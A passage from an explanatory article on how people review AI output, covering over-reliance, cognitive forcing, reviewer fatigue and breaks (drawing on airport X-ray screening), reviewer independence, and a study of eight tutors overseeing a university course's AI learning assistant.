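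Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. This fits a review of more than 100 studies, also described by Communications of the ACM, which found that people generally prefer to avoid mental effort. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than those who don't, so they may be least effective for the reviewers who are most likely to skip the check.

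If users can turn such a feature off, many probably will, as they have with permission prompts. An employer can make it compulsory, but resentful reviewers might enter a careless first answer to get past it. A gentler method is to leave part of the explanation for the person to work out. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected short texts, and found less over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* suggests that easy-to-check explanations may also help.

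Reviewers can easily form their own judgment first when the AI gives a verdict on something they can examine separately, such as a scan. This is harder when the AI has written the whole report or program, because there is nothing to judge until the reviewer opens it. Before opening it, the reviewer could instead write down what a correct result must contain. For the aquarium task, a note that the saving depends on the child's age and the family's home state would have exposed both of the agent's unsupported assumptions. This is too much to expect for every routine command, so it makes most sense for plans and finished work.

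### Breaks, practice and independence

European Union rules allow airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time, and that many airports would find longer sessions more practical. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when their workload was high.

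The 20-minute limit may not suit someone who reads reports at their own pace. An organisation could find its own limit by seeding errors at random points in each session and comparing early catch rates with late ones. If the rate falls after an hour, it could try breaks before then.

Rotation moves people to another task before they tire. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study rotated among four positions about every 20 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers could also alternate between doing a task with AI and doing it without. This would give them a rest from reviewing and some practice in the skill that reviewing requires.

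Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and did not make them significantly faster on average. These results support the case for practice without AI, but they concern people learning something new and do not show how much practice an expert needs to stay competent.

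Mitchell and colleagues also want reviewers who do not benefit from approving the work. This is difficult with personal AI agents, because the user who checks the work usually wants it finished. In a company, a colleague can do the review, but that colleague is only partly independent if a manager judges both of them by how much they complete. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend rewarding careful review and removing output targets that discourage it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Accountability might have the opposite effect if people mainly feel answerable for delays.

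### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, 2026) spent three months following eight tutors on a university statistics course as they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

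At first, the tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. One said it took time "for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. In week nine the researchers added several features to the interface and changed the assistant's instructions once to reflect the tutors' comments.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Choosing conversations with a filter | Tutors found the work more stimulating |
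| Sharing conversations with other tutors | Tutors valued the sense of community |
| Receiving comments on their feedback | Tutors valued it but wanted it more often |
| Sending messages to students | Some tutors felt they could intervene more directly |
| Saving conversations for later | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to prepare talks with colleagues |
| Changing the assistant's behaviour once | Tutors saw more purpose in the work but wanted continuous changes |

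The filter probably helped because it let tutors control what they read. In an earlier workshop study by some of the same researchers, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check them all and found this frustrating and ineffective. But a filter can bias measurements of what reviewers catch, because the conversations tutors choose are not a random sample.

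The interface could not solve two of the tutors' main problems. The first was that they could not see the effect of their work. Faas and colleagues argue that this requires tutors' comments to regularly change the assistant, but the lecturer had wanted to check the quality of the comments before allowing that. The second was that the tutors disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one tutor noticed having judged the same behaviour differently in two conversations. A better interface can make such disagreements visible, but someone responsible for the course has to decide what counts as good help. Nobody can calculate a catch rate until there is an agreed definition of an error.

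The tutors also enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers. Faas and colleagues see a risk in this, because a reviewer who learns the subject from an AI system may start to judge the system by its own standards.

The study measured how tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. The tutors used the new features for only about three weeks, near the end of term, when their other work was also increasing. With eight people and no comparison group, the study can identify problems worth looking for elsewhere, but it can't show that a more engaging interface leads to better review.
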